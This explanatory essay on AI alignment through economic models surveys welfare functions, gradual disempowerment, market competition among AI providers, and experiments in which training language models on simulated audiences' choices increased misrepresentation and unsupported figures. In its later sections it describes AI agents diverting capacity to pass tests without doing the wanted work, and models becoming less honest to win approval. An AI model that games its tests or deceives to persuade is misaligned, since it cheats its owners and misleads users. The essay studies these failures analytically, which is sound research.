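One way around the theorem is to use a social welfare function, which scores each option by how much people gain as well as how they rank the options. The utilitarian version adds up everyone's utility, while the Rawlsian version, named after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the utility of the worst-off person. If one policy gives two people utilities of 10 and 2, and another gives them 5 and 5, the first scores higher on the utilitarian function (12 against 10) and the second scores higher on the Rawlsian function (5 against 2). Korinek and Balwit expect such functions to appeal to AI developers, who already train systems to maximise numbers. But someone has to choose the function and decide how to compare one person's gain with another's, and a bad choice does harm even if the intentions are good.

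Korinek and Balwit therefore suggest using only the comparisons on which people agree. Society may agree that A is better than both B and C but not on how B compares with C. The agreed comparisons form a partial ordering, and they call a system socially aligned if its choices never contradict that ordering. When the ordering doesn't rank two options, people may be content to let the operator choose, as they usually are with the design of a new product. Otherwise the choice will be contentious whatever the system does, and political institutions have to settle it. Rights are a familiar way to express a partial ordering, since they protect a few things firmly and leave the rest open. Larger groups usually agree on less, so a system that serves the whole world gets less guidance than one that serves a town.

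Complete agreement is rare, and Korinek and Balwit would also accept near-universal agreement. That weaker standard brings back a version of Condorcet's problem. If 100 people rank 100 options in the same circular order but each starts at a different option, every option beats the next one by 99 votes to 1, and the last beats the first by the same margin. Real disagreements are unlikely to be this regular, but only unanimity guarantees that such cycles never occur.

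LaCroix is more pessimistic, arguing that the set of values everyone shares shrinks to almost nothing as the group grows, apart from ideas such as fairness that are too abstract to guide a system. The two views are partly compatible. Agreement that saving lives is good rules out some actions, which is enough for a constraint but not for a reward, because a reward has to score every action. A partial ordering could therefore limit an AI system while its operator supplies the rest of the objective.

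Markets mostly avoid the need for a common ranking, because Ana can buy a spade and Ben a football. By contrast, LaCroix points out that the usual training on human feedback fits a model to people's average preferences and smooths over their differences. Markets, however, weight people's wishes in proportion to their money. Goldstein and Salib accept that an extra dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, and they rely on taxes and transfers to correct for this. Markets also can't settle what to do with the empty plot if the neighbours own it jointly.

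### Who has the right to change it

Few people think a developer needs a model's consent to change its goals. A government that tried to change its citizens' goals as thoroughly would be indoctrinating them. Governments can pass laws, set taxes and try to persuade, but the people whose behaviour they want to change are entitled to object and vote against them. Institutional reform therefore has to be legitimate as well as effective.

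As an AI system comes into wide use, its developer's decisions raise the same issue, because they affect many people who had no say in them. The philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling propose that a system can count as aligned if people accept the procedure that set its goals, even if they disagree about the goals. LaCroix thinks a fair procedure would reduce conflict over who decides, but that the agreed goal could still be badly specified and people could still be unable to check whether the system follows it. He also doubts that any real procedure can be completely fair when some participants have much more power and expertise than others.

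Goldstein and Salib discuss an extreme case in which people build a superintelligent AI to work out how society should live, and most people reject its conclusions. Society could require everyone to obey the AI, or it could let the AI argue its case in public with no special power to impose it. They favour the second option, though they admit that the AI might then have little effect. Even if the AI's conclusions were correct, that alone would not give it a right to rule.

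### Three ways to be misaligned

LaCroix fits many of these differences into one framework with three axes. The objectives axis concerns how well the system's formal goal matches the true goal, the information axis concerns how well people can observe and verify what the system does, and the principals axis concerns whose interests count. A system can do well on two axes and fail on the third. For example, a transparent system with an accurate objective may still serve one group at another's expense.

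He divides the information axis as economists do. It includes non-verifiability (the principal cannot check the work), moral hazard (she cannot see the agent's actions), and adverse selection (she did not know enough about the agent when she chose it). Buyers of an opaque language model can face all three at once, much like a firm that hires a stranger to do work it does not understand.

Progress on one axis can make progress on another harder. Consulting more groups makes the objective harder to write down, and a more accurate objective may require data and methods that outsiders find harder to inspect. LaCroix therefore expects alignment to get harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more kinds of people. He contrasts general-purpose models with AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which has a narrow goal and few people with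 conflicting interests in it. He presents this expectation as a structural claim rather than a theorem, and AlphaFold's success alone is weak evidence for it.

LaCroix also claims that for complex goals, no one can measure how misaligned a system is, even in principle. Measuring it would require a formal statement of the true goal, and anyone who had one could use it as the objective. This claim is too strong if it means people cannot tell better from worse, since the voters in Goldstein and Salib's account can recognise a bad government without being able to describe the ideal one.

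### Repairing one problem at a time

An example shows how these failures interact. Suppose a company uses an AI system to choose its output, *q*. Its profit is 12*q* − *q*², and each unit causes 4 of harm to other people, so net welfare is profit minus 4*q*. An obedient AI maximizes profit by choosing *q* = 6. Profit is then 36, harm is 24 and net welfare is 12.

A tax of 4 per unit makes the company pay for the harm. The same AI now picks *q* = 4, and net welfare rises to 16, the highest possible value. The tax payment itself does not change net welfare because the public gains what the company pays.

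Now suppose the AI misjudges the cost term, *q*². One faulty version counts only half of it, and another overstates it by half.

| How the AI counts costs | Tax per unit | Output | Profit before tax | Harm to others | Net welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 0 | 6 | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| Correctly | 4 | 4 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Half | 0 | 12 | 0 | 48 | −48 |
| Half | 4 | 8 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Half too much | 0 | 4 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
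| Half too much | 4 | 2.7 | 24.9 | 10.7 | 14.2 |

When the AI counts half the cost, correcting the AI alone raises net welfare from −48 to 12, and the tax alone raises it to 0. The company has good reason to correct the AI, because doing so raises its profit from 0 to 36. But it has no reason to go further, and raising net welfare to 16 requires both the correction and the tax.

The overcautious AI gives the opposite result because it already chooses, by accident, the best output for society. Correcting it improves direct alignment but worsens social alignment, because it adds 4 to the company's profit and 8 to the harm, reducing net welfare from 16 to 12. The tax alone also slightly lowers welfare, since it discourages output that was already low enough. Economists call this the theory of the second best, which holds that removing one distortion may do harm when another remains.

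A regulator could in principle compensate for the AI's error. With the AI that counts half the cost, a tax of 8 would lower output to 4 and raise net welfare to 16. With the overcautious AI, the best tax is zero. But to set the right tax, the regulator has to know how the AI is wrong, and the company may not know this either. If the company later corrects the first AI and the tax stays at 8, output falls to 2 and net welfare to 12.

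A simpler approach is to set the tax equal to the harm and let the company fix the AI. Profit after tax then equals net welfare, so any correction that earns the company more money benefits society by the same amount. Different people who know little about each other's field can therefore make the two repairs, provided both get made. Once the tax is in place, the company will fix the AI out of self-interest, but if the AI is fixed first, nothing in the example leads anyone to introduce the tax, and the company has a reason to oppose it.

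The example assumes that the regulator can measure the harm and that each unit causes the same amount. It also assumes there is only one company. With several companies or AI providers, the result would depend on how they compete.

### What greater capability does

In Section 2's models, a stronger optimiser can turn a harmless omission into a disaster. In the tax example, capability can also raise the stakes when the AI makes no mistake, because it scales up whatever result the company's incentives already produce, good or bad. Suppose better AI really halves the cost term. An obedient, untaxed system then produces 12 units for a profit of 72 and a harm of 48, and net welfare doubles from 12 to 24. If each unit did 8 of harm instead of 4, net welfare would fall from −12 to −24.

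All of this assumes a government that wants to set the tax. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, question whether governments would still want to serve people once AI could do most human work. (Deger Turan, a co-author, was affiliated with the AI Objectives Institute.) People influence institutions openly, by voting or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people also influence them implicitly, because institutions cannot function without human work and cooperation. This implicit influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

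Companies serve people largely because people have wages to spend. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator depends on police who might refuse an order. If AI replaces these people, companies and governments lose much of their reason to care what the public wants. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so can be less responsive to their citizens. Competition would push institutions in this direction even if few people wanted it, since those that kept humans in charge would fall behind.

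Using one institution to repair another may only move the problem. For instance, if the state supports people who have lost their wages, they come to depend on the state just as it depends less on them. Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions can drift away from human interests even while every AI system follows its instructions. If they are right, direct alignment could succeed completely and still leave people without influence.

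Cheap AI labour also removes practical friction, the effort that limits how often people do things the rules allow. Korinek and Balwit's example of mass surveillance showed how such limits can protect the public. Public services also depend on these limits. Many set their budgets expecting that only some of the people entitled to a benefit will apply, and the British Department for Work and Pensions bases its budgets on past take-up. If AI agents filled in the forms for everyone, the budget could fall short even though every applicant was entitled to the money and every agent did as it was told.

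*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* credits Piedrahita and colleagues (2026) with the idea that AI can produce a "congested bureaucracy" in this way. Its own evidence is suggestive, but it cannot show how common the problem is or that AI caused it, because it includes a case only if a third party blamed AI for the surge, and only 25 of its cases have figures for demand over time. The paper calls it plausible that governments will put friction back, because no other remedy is available quickly, and that people who need the services will find them harder to use. It does not predict that services will collapse. Some friction is simply bad, however. Schneier on Security's *Friction Is a Feature, an Interview with Bruce Schneier* (2026) gives the example of language barriers, which shut people out of political debate and public services and which machine translation can lower.

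Goldstein and Salib expect markets to benefit from lower friction. Much pollution persists because the people it affects cannot easily find each other, prove the damage and negotiate with the polluter. If AI made all of this easy, they could bargain over the pollution directly, and governments could measure harm more accurately when setting taxes. Lower friction could therefore help markets deal with externalities, but it could also overload the public offices that have to process claims.

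Goldstein and Salib also reply to *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that voters who lose their wages will demand redistribution, and that a democracy will provide it. People would then still have money to spend, and companies would still make what people want to buy. Goldstein and Salib reject the comparison with rentier states. In the theory that Kulveit and colleagues cite, the income has to come from abroad, and only a few citizens are involved in earning it. A state that taxes privately owned AI would depend on the owners' cooperation, and the owners would include a large part of the public if transfers allowed ordinary people to buy shares in AI companies. Even if one company owned all the AI, a majority could vote to tax it heavily or take it over. They also doubt that human labour will necessarily become worthless, because people may keep well-paid work as long as AI is busy with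 something more valuable.

This is a good answer to the claim about money, and it shows that who owns the AI matters a great deal. It is weaker on force. A vote to take over a company works only if someone will enforce it, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about a state whose police and soldiers are AI systems. Goldstein and Salib respond that new technology may also make citizens more dangerous to the state, and that AI agents may have their own goals that bring them into conflict with leaders. Neither response is reassuring, and the second protects people only if the AI agents disobey. Developers who succeeded in making AI obedient would therefore remove a check on whoever commands it.

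Goldstein and Salib's historical evidence has a similar weakness. They note that Marx predicted industrial capitalism would end in crisis, and that democracies built welfare states instead. But democracies did this while industry needed workers and armies needed recruits. In the Acemoglu and Robinson model, too, the elite shares power because it fears a revolt. The disagreement is therefore about whether democratic rights would last after the bargaining power that helped to win them had gone. Norway, which Goldstein and Salib mention, shows that a state can remain responsive to its citizens when oil wealth makes it less dependent on their taxes, although it still needs them to run the country.

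*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. An interruption would give institutions more time to adapt, but it would not show that they could manage without depending on people.

Goldstein and Salib concede that AI could break democracy if each AI had a vote, because copying an AI is cheap and its maker can shape its preferences. Whoever could buy the most computing power could then buy the election. They suggest denying the vote to systems that merely carry out a person's wishes, capping the share of votes that AIs can hold, or limiting how many AIs people may create. The first option requires election officials to distinguish a system with its own preferences from one that its maker has trained to appear independent.

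## Economic models of markets that use misaligned AI

The company in the tax example had no rivals and only one AI system. With several companies or AI providers, competition might make up for badly specified AI objectives, because customers can go elsewhere, or it might make matters worse, because careful companies fall behind. Economic models support both possibilities, depending on who bears the losses when the AI goes wrong and what a company gains by being careful.

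### Several misaligned advisers

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether a person can do as well with several misaligned AI models as with one perfectly aligned model. In their setup, a user must choose an action, and several AI providers know something relevant that she does not. Each provider cares which action she takes, and its preferences differ from hers. The providers first fix how their models will converse, which corresponds to training and releasing a model. The user, who knows how each model behaves, then talks to all of them, works out what their answers imply and chooses the action that is best for her.

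Every provider may be misaligned, but some weighted average of their utility functions must come close to the user's own. The set of all weighted averages of these functions is called their convex hull. The alignment error, ε, is the largest gap between the best average and the user's utility, ignoring any constant difference. The main theorem is that in every Nash equilibrium, where no provider can gain by changing only its own model, the user's utility (on a scale from 0 to 1) is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned model would have given her.

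For example, suppose a buyer gives equal weight to low cost and quality when choosing a laptop. Laptop A scores 9 out of 10 for low cost and 3 for quality. Laptop B scores 4 for low cost and 9 for quality, but only the AI advisers know its quality. The buyer expects its quality to be about 6, so without advice she would buy A.

| Who judges | Weights on low cost and quality | Score of A | Score of B |
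|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 50/50 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Cost-minded adviser | 80/20 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Quality-minded adviser | 20/80 | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| Moderate adviser | 60/40 | 6.6 | 6.0 |

If she consults both the cost-minded and the quality-minded adviser, the cost-minded one would rather not discuss B's quality, but the quality-minded one tells her about it and she buys B. If B's quality were only 6, A would suit her better. The quality-minded adviser would still like to sell her B, but the cost-minded adviser would gain by telling her the truth. An equal mix of the advisers' weights is exactly 50/50, so ε is zero and she does as well as she would with an aligned adviser.

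If the moderate adviser replaces the quality-minded one, every mix of 80/20 and 60/40 puts at least 60 per cent of the weight on cost. Both advisers prefer A however good B is, so neither has a reason to mention B's quality, and the buyer learns nothing from their silence. She buys A and loses half a point. If laptops can score from 0 to 10 on each count, ε is 0.1 and the guarantee is 0.2 weaker. The 0.2 is an upper limit on her loss, which here is only 0.05 on the same scale.

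In the proof, one provider hypothetically switches to giving the user everything she needs to find her best action. She would then choose that action, whichever provider had switched. In equilibrium no provider gains from switching, so the switch would not raise any weighted average of the providers' utilities. But one of those averages is nearly the same as the user's utility, so she would not gain much either and must already be doing almost as well as she can.

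This is demanding for the user, who has to know how every model behaves and draw the right conclusions from all their answers. Collina and colleagues therefore also study a user who tests each model and then relies only on the one that serves her best. She gets a similar guarantee, and her approach is closer to how a company chooses a supplier. But her test has to measure what she wants, or the providers will compete to do well on a proxy.

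They also checked whether weighted averages come close to what people want. They made 100 AI "personas" by rephrasing a prompt and had them judge moral scenarios and films, then compared language models' answers to opinion surveys with those of individual people. In every test, the best average was substantially closer to the target than the best single model. The best average can't do worse, because it may put all its weight on one model, so only the size of the improvement is informative. The moral scenario test is also rather favourable to averaging, since its target came from the same prompt that the researchers rephrased. The survey data are a harder test because the targets are real people's answers.

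### A bias that every provider shares

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Each model favours its sponsor's drug, but a gain for one company is a loss for another, so the biases cancel when averaged. But if every company would rather the doctor prescribed some drug than recommended exercise, averaging cannot remove that bias, because all the models share it.

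The theorem covers a shared bias only by making ε larger. If the bias is worth up to 0.1 to every provider and their other biases cancel, ε is 0.05 and the guarantee weakens by 0.1. Adding more providers with the same bias does not help. Providers could easily share a bias if they use similar data and training methods, or if they all earn more when people use their products more. Strimling and colleagues' finding that different language models tend to misjudge the same social norms is a reason to take this possibility seriously, though it concerns the models' knowledge rather than their objectives. The guarantee also doesn't cover collusion, because a Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from changing one model at a time.

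The theorem also concerns only the user's utility, and the user may be a fraudster who wants help with forged invoices. If every provider objects to fraud, their shared bias against him protects the public. A single provider willing to help would remove that protection. More variety among providers can therefore improve what Korinek and Balwit call direct alignment while making social alignment worse.

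### Firms that pay for their AI's mistakes

A company that builds AI into its services may lose reputation or face penalties when the AI makes mistakes. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies how much safety these consequences produce when one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms. In one example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbot may give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking.

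The provider first decides how much safety training to do and then bargains with each firm over a fee. Each firm can add its own safety training before it competes for customers by choosing how much to sell. In this model, misalignment means that the AI causes accidents, which become rarer with more training data. The firms, not the provider, pay for these accidents.

Competition gives each firm an extra reason to invest in safety. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. The agency gains those customers, but the industry as a whole does not. Competing firms therefore invest more in safety than they would if they maximised their joint profit.

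They do not necessarily invest more than is good for society, because consumers also benefit when costs fall. Tsoy defines market welfare as profits plus what consumers gain from the goods they buy. With *m* firms, and a number γ between 0 and 1 for how similar their products are, firms' own investment exceeds the best level for market welfare only if:

γ²(*m* − 1) + γ > 2

This never happens with two firms. Three firms are enough if their products are very similar (γ = 0.9), but it takes eight if the products are moderately similar (γ = 0.5). The table applies Tsoy's formulas to four firms, assuming that doubling the safety training data halves the cost of preventable accidents. It shows how much effective safety training each firm's AI gets when the firms add to the provider's work. Each row is scaled so that the best level for industry profit is 100.

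| Similarity of products (γ) | Best for industry profit | Chosen by competing firms | Best for market welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 141 | 150 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 186 | 169 |

Market welfare leaves out any harm to consumers that the firms do not pay for, so the second row may only appear to show too much safety. If more training could prevent all of this harm, four competing firms with very similar products would invest too little once the harm exceeded about 26 per cent of the firms' own preventable accident costs. The uncompensated harm from bad medical or legal advice could well be larger than that.

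Adding competitors can also reduce safety. Under the same assumption about training data, with γ = 0.5, going from two firms to four lowers the safety level each firm aims for by about 13 per cent, and going to eight lowers it by 28 per cent, because each firm has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of training. The provider's training, by contrast, helps every firm and becomes more worthwhile as the number of firms grows. Total safety can therefore fall as the first few rivals enter and rise again once there are many.

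The provider may invest too little in training because it receives only part of what that work is worth to the firms. Suppose it charges subscriptions and has the same bargaining power as each firm, and its training carries over to the firms' tasks with an exponent of one half. As long as the firms still add training of their own, the provider does only a quarter of the training that would be best for the provider and the firms together. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more, but negotiating fees separately does not lead the provider to do more.

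### Audits, fines and liability

A regulator could audit the provider and require a minimum amount of safety training. If the firms still do some training themselves, they cut it by exactly as much as the provider's contribution rises. The final level of safety stays the same, but one provider now does work that each firm would otherwise repeat. The final product becomes safer only if the required minimum exceeds the firms' own target. If the minimum is too high, the provider may leave the market.

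A minimum standard for the firms' finished products raises safety whenever it is higher than the level they would have chosen, but it also costs them money and may lead them to stop using the AI. Fines also reduce profits, but they work more like the tax in the earlier example, by making accidents more expensive. If doubling the data halves preventable accident costs, a fine that makes these accidents four times as costly doubles the level of safety the firms aim for. Subsidies for safety training don't reduce profits, but somebody has to pay for them.

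Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fee, which rises to cover the provider's new costs. Adding new liability does affect safety. It makes accidents more expensive, but it also makes the whole business less profitable, which can reduce investment if training cannot prevent most of the accidents.

Tsoy assumes that audits and fines work perfectly. In an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, with one provider and one firm, weak regulation could reduce safety, but this does not happen in Tsoy's model. Tsoy also assumes that the AI does not let one firm drive the others out of business, and leaves out catastrophic risks. The encouraging result about competition therefore applies to ordinary mistakes that the firms themselves pay for.

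### AI agents that divert capacity

Some failures spread beyond the firm that uses the AI. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models an economy where this happens. The owners of many small firms install computing capacity and let AI agents decide how to use it. An agent can put the capacity into useful work or divert some of it to an unauthorised task, such as passing performance tests without producing the software the owner wanted. The agent values both the firm's expected profit and the score it gets from the unauthorised task. The owner knows this but cannot prevent it.

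The more capacity the agents divert in total, the more likely they are to cause a common loss that destroys part of every firm's output. As an example of how an agent's actions can harm other firms, Pinter cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Market prices restrain the agents to some degree. When agents divert capacity, useful AI work becomes scarce and each remaining unit adds more to profit. Firms with less useful AI also demand less labour, so wages fall, which makes useful work more profitable still. In one of Pinter's numerical examples, if agents diverted half of all capacity, the last unit of useful work would add 59 per cent more to profit at the old wages and 74 per cent more after wages had adjusted. An agent therefore gives up more profit for each unit it diverts. This restrains the agent only because it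 cares about profit, and it doesn't change the agent's objective.

The common loss weakens this restraint because it reduces profits but not the agent's score on the tests. In the same example, the loss destroys 99 per cent of output and would be about 92 per cent likely if agents diverted half of all capacity. At that risk, the last unit of useful work would be worth only about 16 per cent as much to the agent as it would be with no diversion. An agent that expects others to divert capacity therefore has more reason to do the same.

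As a result, the same economy can settle into very different states. In the example, agents may divert about 3 per cent of capacity or about 87 per cent. There is also an equilibrium at 35 per cent, but small changes in expectations lead the economy away from it. If the loss reduced the test score by the same proportion as profits, expected losses would no longer encourage diversion in this way.

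Pinter also asked four commercial language models for plausible parameter values. Each of their twelve central assessments implied a single equilibrium, in which agents divert 1 to 7 per cent of capacity and the probability of a common loss is 0.1 to 1.3 per cent. This is weak evidence about real systems, because the low diversion came mostly from the language models' assumptions. Two of the scenarios they supplied implied loss probabilities of about 68 and 83 per cent.

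### What investors leave out

When owners decide how much capacity to install, they consider that a common loss would reduce their dividends. But each firm is too small to noticeably change the risk of that loss, so its owner treats the risk as given. When every owner does this, total capacity grows, agents divert more of it, and the loss becomes more likely for everyone. The expansion also raises wages, which weakens the restraint on the agents. In a numerical example with one industry, owners install 1 unit of capacity when 0.86 would be best for people overall. A small coordinated cut would therefore help, and a charge on capacity is one way to achieve it.

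With two industries, the result can reverse. Suppose one makes software, the other makes devices, and consumers want both together. More AI capacity in the device industry makes devices plentiful and software relatively scarce, so the price of software rises and the software industry's AI agents return to useful work. In Pinter's example, an extra unit of capacity in the device industry slightly lowers total diversion, while an extra unit in the software industry raises it by 0.63 units. A charge on software capacity then raises welfare, and the same charge on device capacity lowers it. This reversal disappears if consumers can easily replace one product with the other. A regulator would need to know a lot about both industries to set the right charges.

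Owners could also pay to check their agents' work, for example with hidden tests. If every firm checks more, useful production and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and offsets some of the benefit, so more checking doesn't always raise welfare. Pinter finds that shifting a little spending from new capacity to checking does raise welfare, at least when firms start from the spending levels they would choose for themselves and the risk of a common loss responds to diversion.

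### A race to be first

The owners in Pinter's model neglect a shared risk, but they gain nothing by outpacing one another. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain ability and chooses how careful to be. Caution slows a team down, and the fastest team wins. The winner's caution determines the probability that its AI works safely. If the AI is unsafe, the resulting disaster is equally bad for every team.

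Suppose two teams know each other's ability, and complete caution, a safety level of 1, slows a team by one unit. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them. If the leading team is 0.3 units ahead, it can choose a safety level of up to 0.3/*e* without giving the other team a reason to cut its own caution and overtake. With *e* = 1, where losing is as bad as a disaster, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and disaster is 70 per cent likely. With *e* = 0.5, the risk falls to 40 per cent. With *e* at 0.3 or below, the leader can be completely careful.

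Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman find that more teams and greater enmity between them can increase the danger. More surprisingly, better information about the teams' abilities can also increase it. An agreement to share the benefits of winning would have the same effect as reducing enmity, provided the teams trusted each other to keep it.

### Why the models disagree

The models describe different kinds of competition, and caution has different consequences in each.

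| Model | What the competitors want | What caution or honesty does for a competitor | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collina and colleagues | Influence over a user's decision | Gains influence when others mislead her | The user |
| Tsoy | Customers | Cuts accident costs and wins customers | Mainly the firm using the AI |
| Pinter | Profit from AI capacity | Gives up some profit to make everyone safer | All firms and workers |
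| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | To be first | Slows the team down | Everyone |

Suppose a company could spend an extra month testing a new AI system. The testing may win customers by making the system cause fewer accidents, but the delay may lose customers to a rival that releases first. Tsoy's model includes only the gain, and the race model includes only the loss. In a market with both effects, the company would benefit from testing if the gain were larger. Neither model uses data from real companies, so they don't show which effect is larger in practice.

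Even when a firm's caution attracts customers, they pay only for the safety that benefits them. Pinter's common loss falls on everyone, so a firm that helps prevent it receives only a tiny part of the benefit. The providers in Collina and colleagues' model avoid this problem because the user they advise is also the person who suffers from bad advice. These providers can also be honest without spending money or losing time, although they may give up some influence over the user's choice.

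A company that sells a chatbot to travel agencies while racing to train a more powerful model faces more than one kind of competition, which may make it more careful about advice on cancelled bookings and less careful about dangerous capabilities. A fine can make the company more careful about bad advice because it expects to be around to pay. The kind of disaster in the race model may leave nobody to collect a fine, so rules to prevent it would have to take effect before the company releases the system.

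## Experiments that put language models under commercial pressure

Whether competition makes AI systems more or less careful depends on quantities that the economic models assume. Laboratory experiments can measure some of these quantities in real language models. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied the effect of a market signal by training models on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users, then checking whether the models had become less honest. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, studied the effect of organisation without training the model. They gave it the same job alone and as a team of agents with separate roles, and compared the results.

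### Training on an audience's choices

El and Zou used two small models that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 training items and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou prompted the models to be honest as well as persuasive. In the sales task, for example, they instructed the model to encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description".

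The audience was 20 personas drawn from a collection of character sketches, all played by GPT-4o-mini. The paper's examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*. For each item, the model wrote two messages, and every persona commented on both and chose one.

El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they discarded the losing message and trained the model to reproduce the one most personas preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it. In text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what each persona had said about the two messages. These comments may explain the vote, for example by showing that personas liked the part about battery life but found the rest too long.

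Neither method rewards dishonesty directly, but dishonesty can spread if it helps messages win. Suppose one pitch in 100 contains a false claim, and such a pitch beats an honest one 60 per cent of the time. About 1.2 in 100 winning pitches will then contain a false claim, and a model that learns to imitate the winners will make false claims about 20 per cent more often than before.

This is a version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem of the teacher and the test. The personas saw only the messages, not the product descriptions, so they could reward a persuasive pitch but could not penalise an invented detail.

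### How the experiment measured harm

After training, a different model, GPT-4o, compared each test message with its source and answered a yes-or-no question, which El and Zou call a probe. For sales, the question was whether the pitch involved conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive, a standard taken from American consumer protection law. For elections and social media, the disinformation probe was whether the message contained any number that was not in the source. GPT-4o also checked election messages for charged populist phrases such as "take back", and social media messages for encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts.

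Some of these questions measure the intended harms poorly. A post that adds a correct figure from the model's memory counts as disinformation, but a post with an invented quotation and no numbers does not. Populist phrases may also summarize a populist candidate fairly. El and Zou argue that such language is still a sign of misalignment when a model adopts it because it wins votes.

They checked each probe against human judgements on 20 messages. Four of the probes matched the human judgements on 18 of the 20, and the probe for encouragement of harmful acts matched on 16, with GPT-4o missing four of ten cases. This is a small sample for checking harms that occur in only one or two messages in a hundred. At that frequency, if a probe wrongly flagged even 1 per cent of honest messages, those errors would make up a large share of the recorded cases.

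### More persuasive and sometimes less honest

The table shows how often the simulated audience preferred each trained model to its untrained version, and how often the probe found misrepresentation (in sales) or unsupported numbers (in elections and social media).

| Task | Model | Training | Win rate | Harm before | Harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
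| Sales | Qwen | Text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama | Text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections | Qwen | Text feedback | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Llama | Text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
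| Social media | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Social media | Qwen | Text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| Social media | Llama | Text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The "6.3% increase in sales" in El and Zou's abstract is an excess win rate, meaning that the trained model's win rate was 6.3 percentage points above 50 per cent. The experiment did not measure sales, because each persona had to choose one of two pitches, with no option to buy nothing.

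The relative increases in harm also sound larger than the absolute ones. Misrepresentation by Qwen rose by 57 per cent after rejection fine-tuning, from about 9 flagged pitches in 1,024 to about 15. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The increase in unsupported numbers in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 to about 49 after text feedback, is much harder to attribute to chance. In one of these posts, about a bombing in Quetta, Qwen changed the death toll from the article's 78 to 80.

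Populist language rose from 26.7 to about 30 per cent of Qwen's campaign statements and from 23.0 to about 25 per cent of Llama's. Encouragement of harmful acts also became slightly more common but stayed below 2 per cent for both models.

The exception was Llama's social media posts, which won more often after training but contained fewer unsupported numbers. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model allows for this, since tasks can support each other. El and Zou note the exception but don't explain it.

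The abstract also combines results from different models or training methods. The 6.3 per cent gain in sales comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, when misrepresentation rose by 5.7 per cent, but the 14.0 per cent rise in deception paired with it comes from Llama after text feedback. For elections, the 4.9 per cent gain comes from Llama after text feedback, but the increases of 22.3 per cent in disinformation and 12.5 per cent in populism come from Qwen after rejection fine-tuning. Qwen gained only 2.4 points, and Llama's increases in disinformation and populism were 26.2 and 8.5 per cent. Only the social media figures all come from the same model and method.

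### Was the audience to blame?

In the sales results, Qwen had the largest relative increase in misrepresentation but barely became more persuasive. If the pressure to persuade caused the harm, one would instead expect more harm where training made a model more persuasive.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether each person lived in a city or the countryside. Qwen's win rate in sales rose to 54.0 per cent with rejection fine-tuning and 57.8 per cent with text feedback, yet misrepresentation rose by only 8.5 and 6.0 per cent. Averaged over both models and methods, misrepresentation increased by 18.0 per cent and populism by 19.3 per cent, disinformation in elections did not change, and encouragement of harmful acts fell by 5.7 per cent. El and Zou conclude that the effects on populism and misrepresentation are robust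 and that the others depend more on the audience.

Fine-tuning might also make a model less accurate regardless of what the audience prefers. Picking the better of two messages can at most double the frequency of a rare flaw, even if the flawed message wins every time, but unsupported numbers in Qwen's social media posts nearly tripled after text feedback. The counts are too small to be sure, but this suggests that the audience's choices don't explain the whole increase. Researchers could test this by training another model on messages picked at random from the same pairs. If that model became equally inaccurate, the market signal would not be the cause. El and Zou compared their trained models only with untrained ones. Their margins of error come from running each probe three times, so they don't account for differences between training runs.

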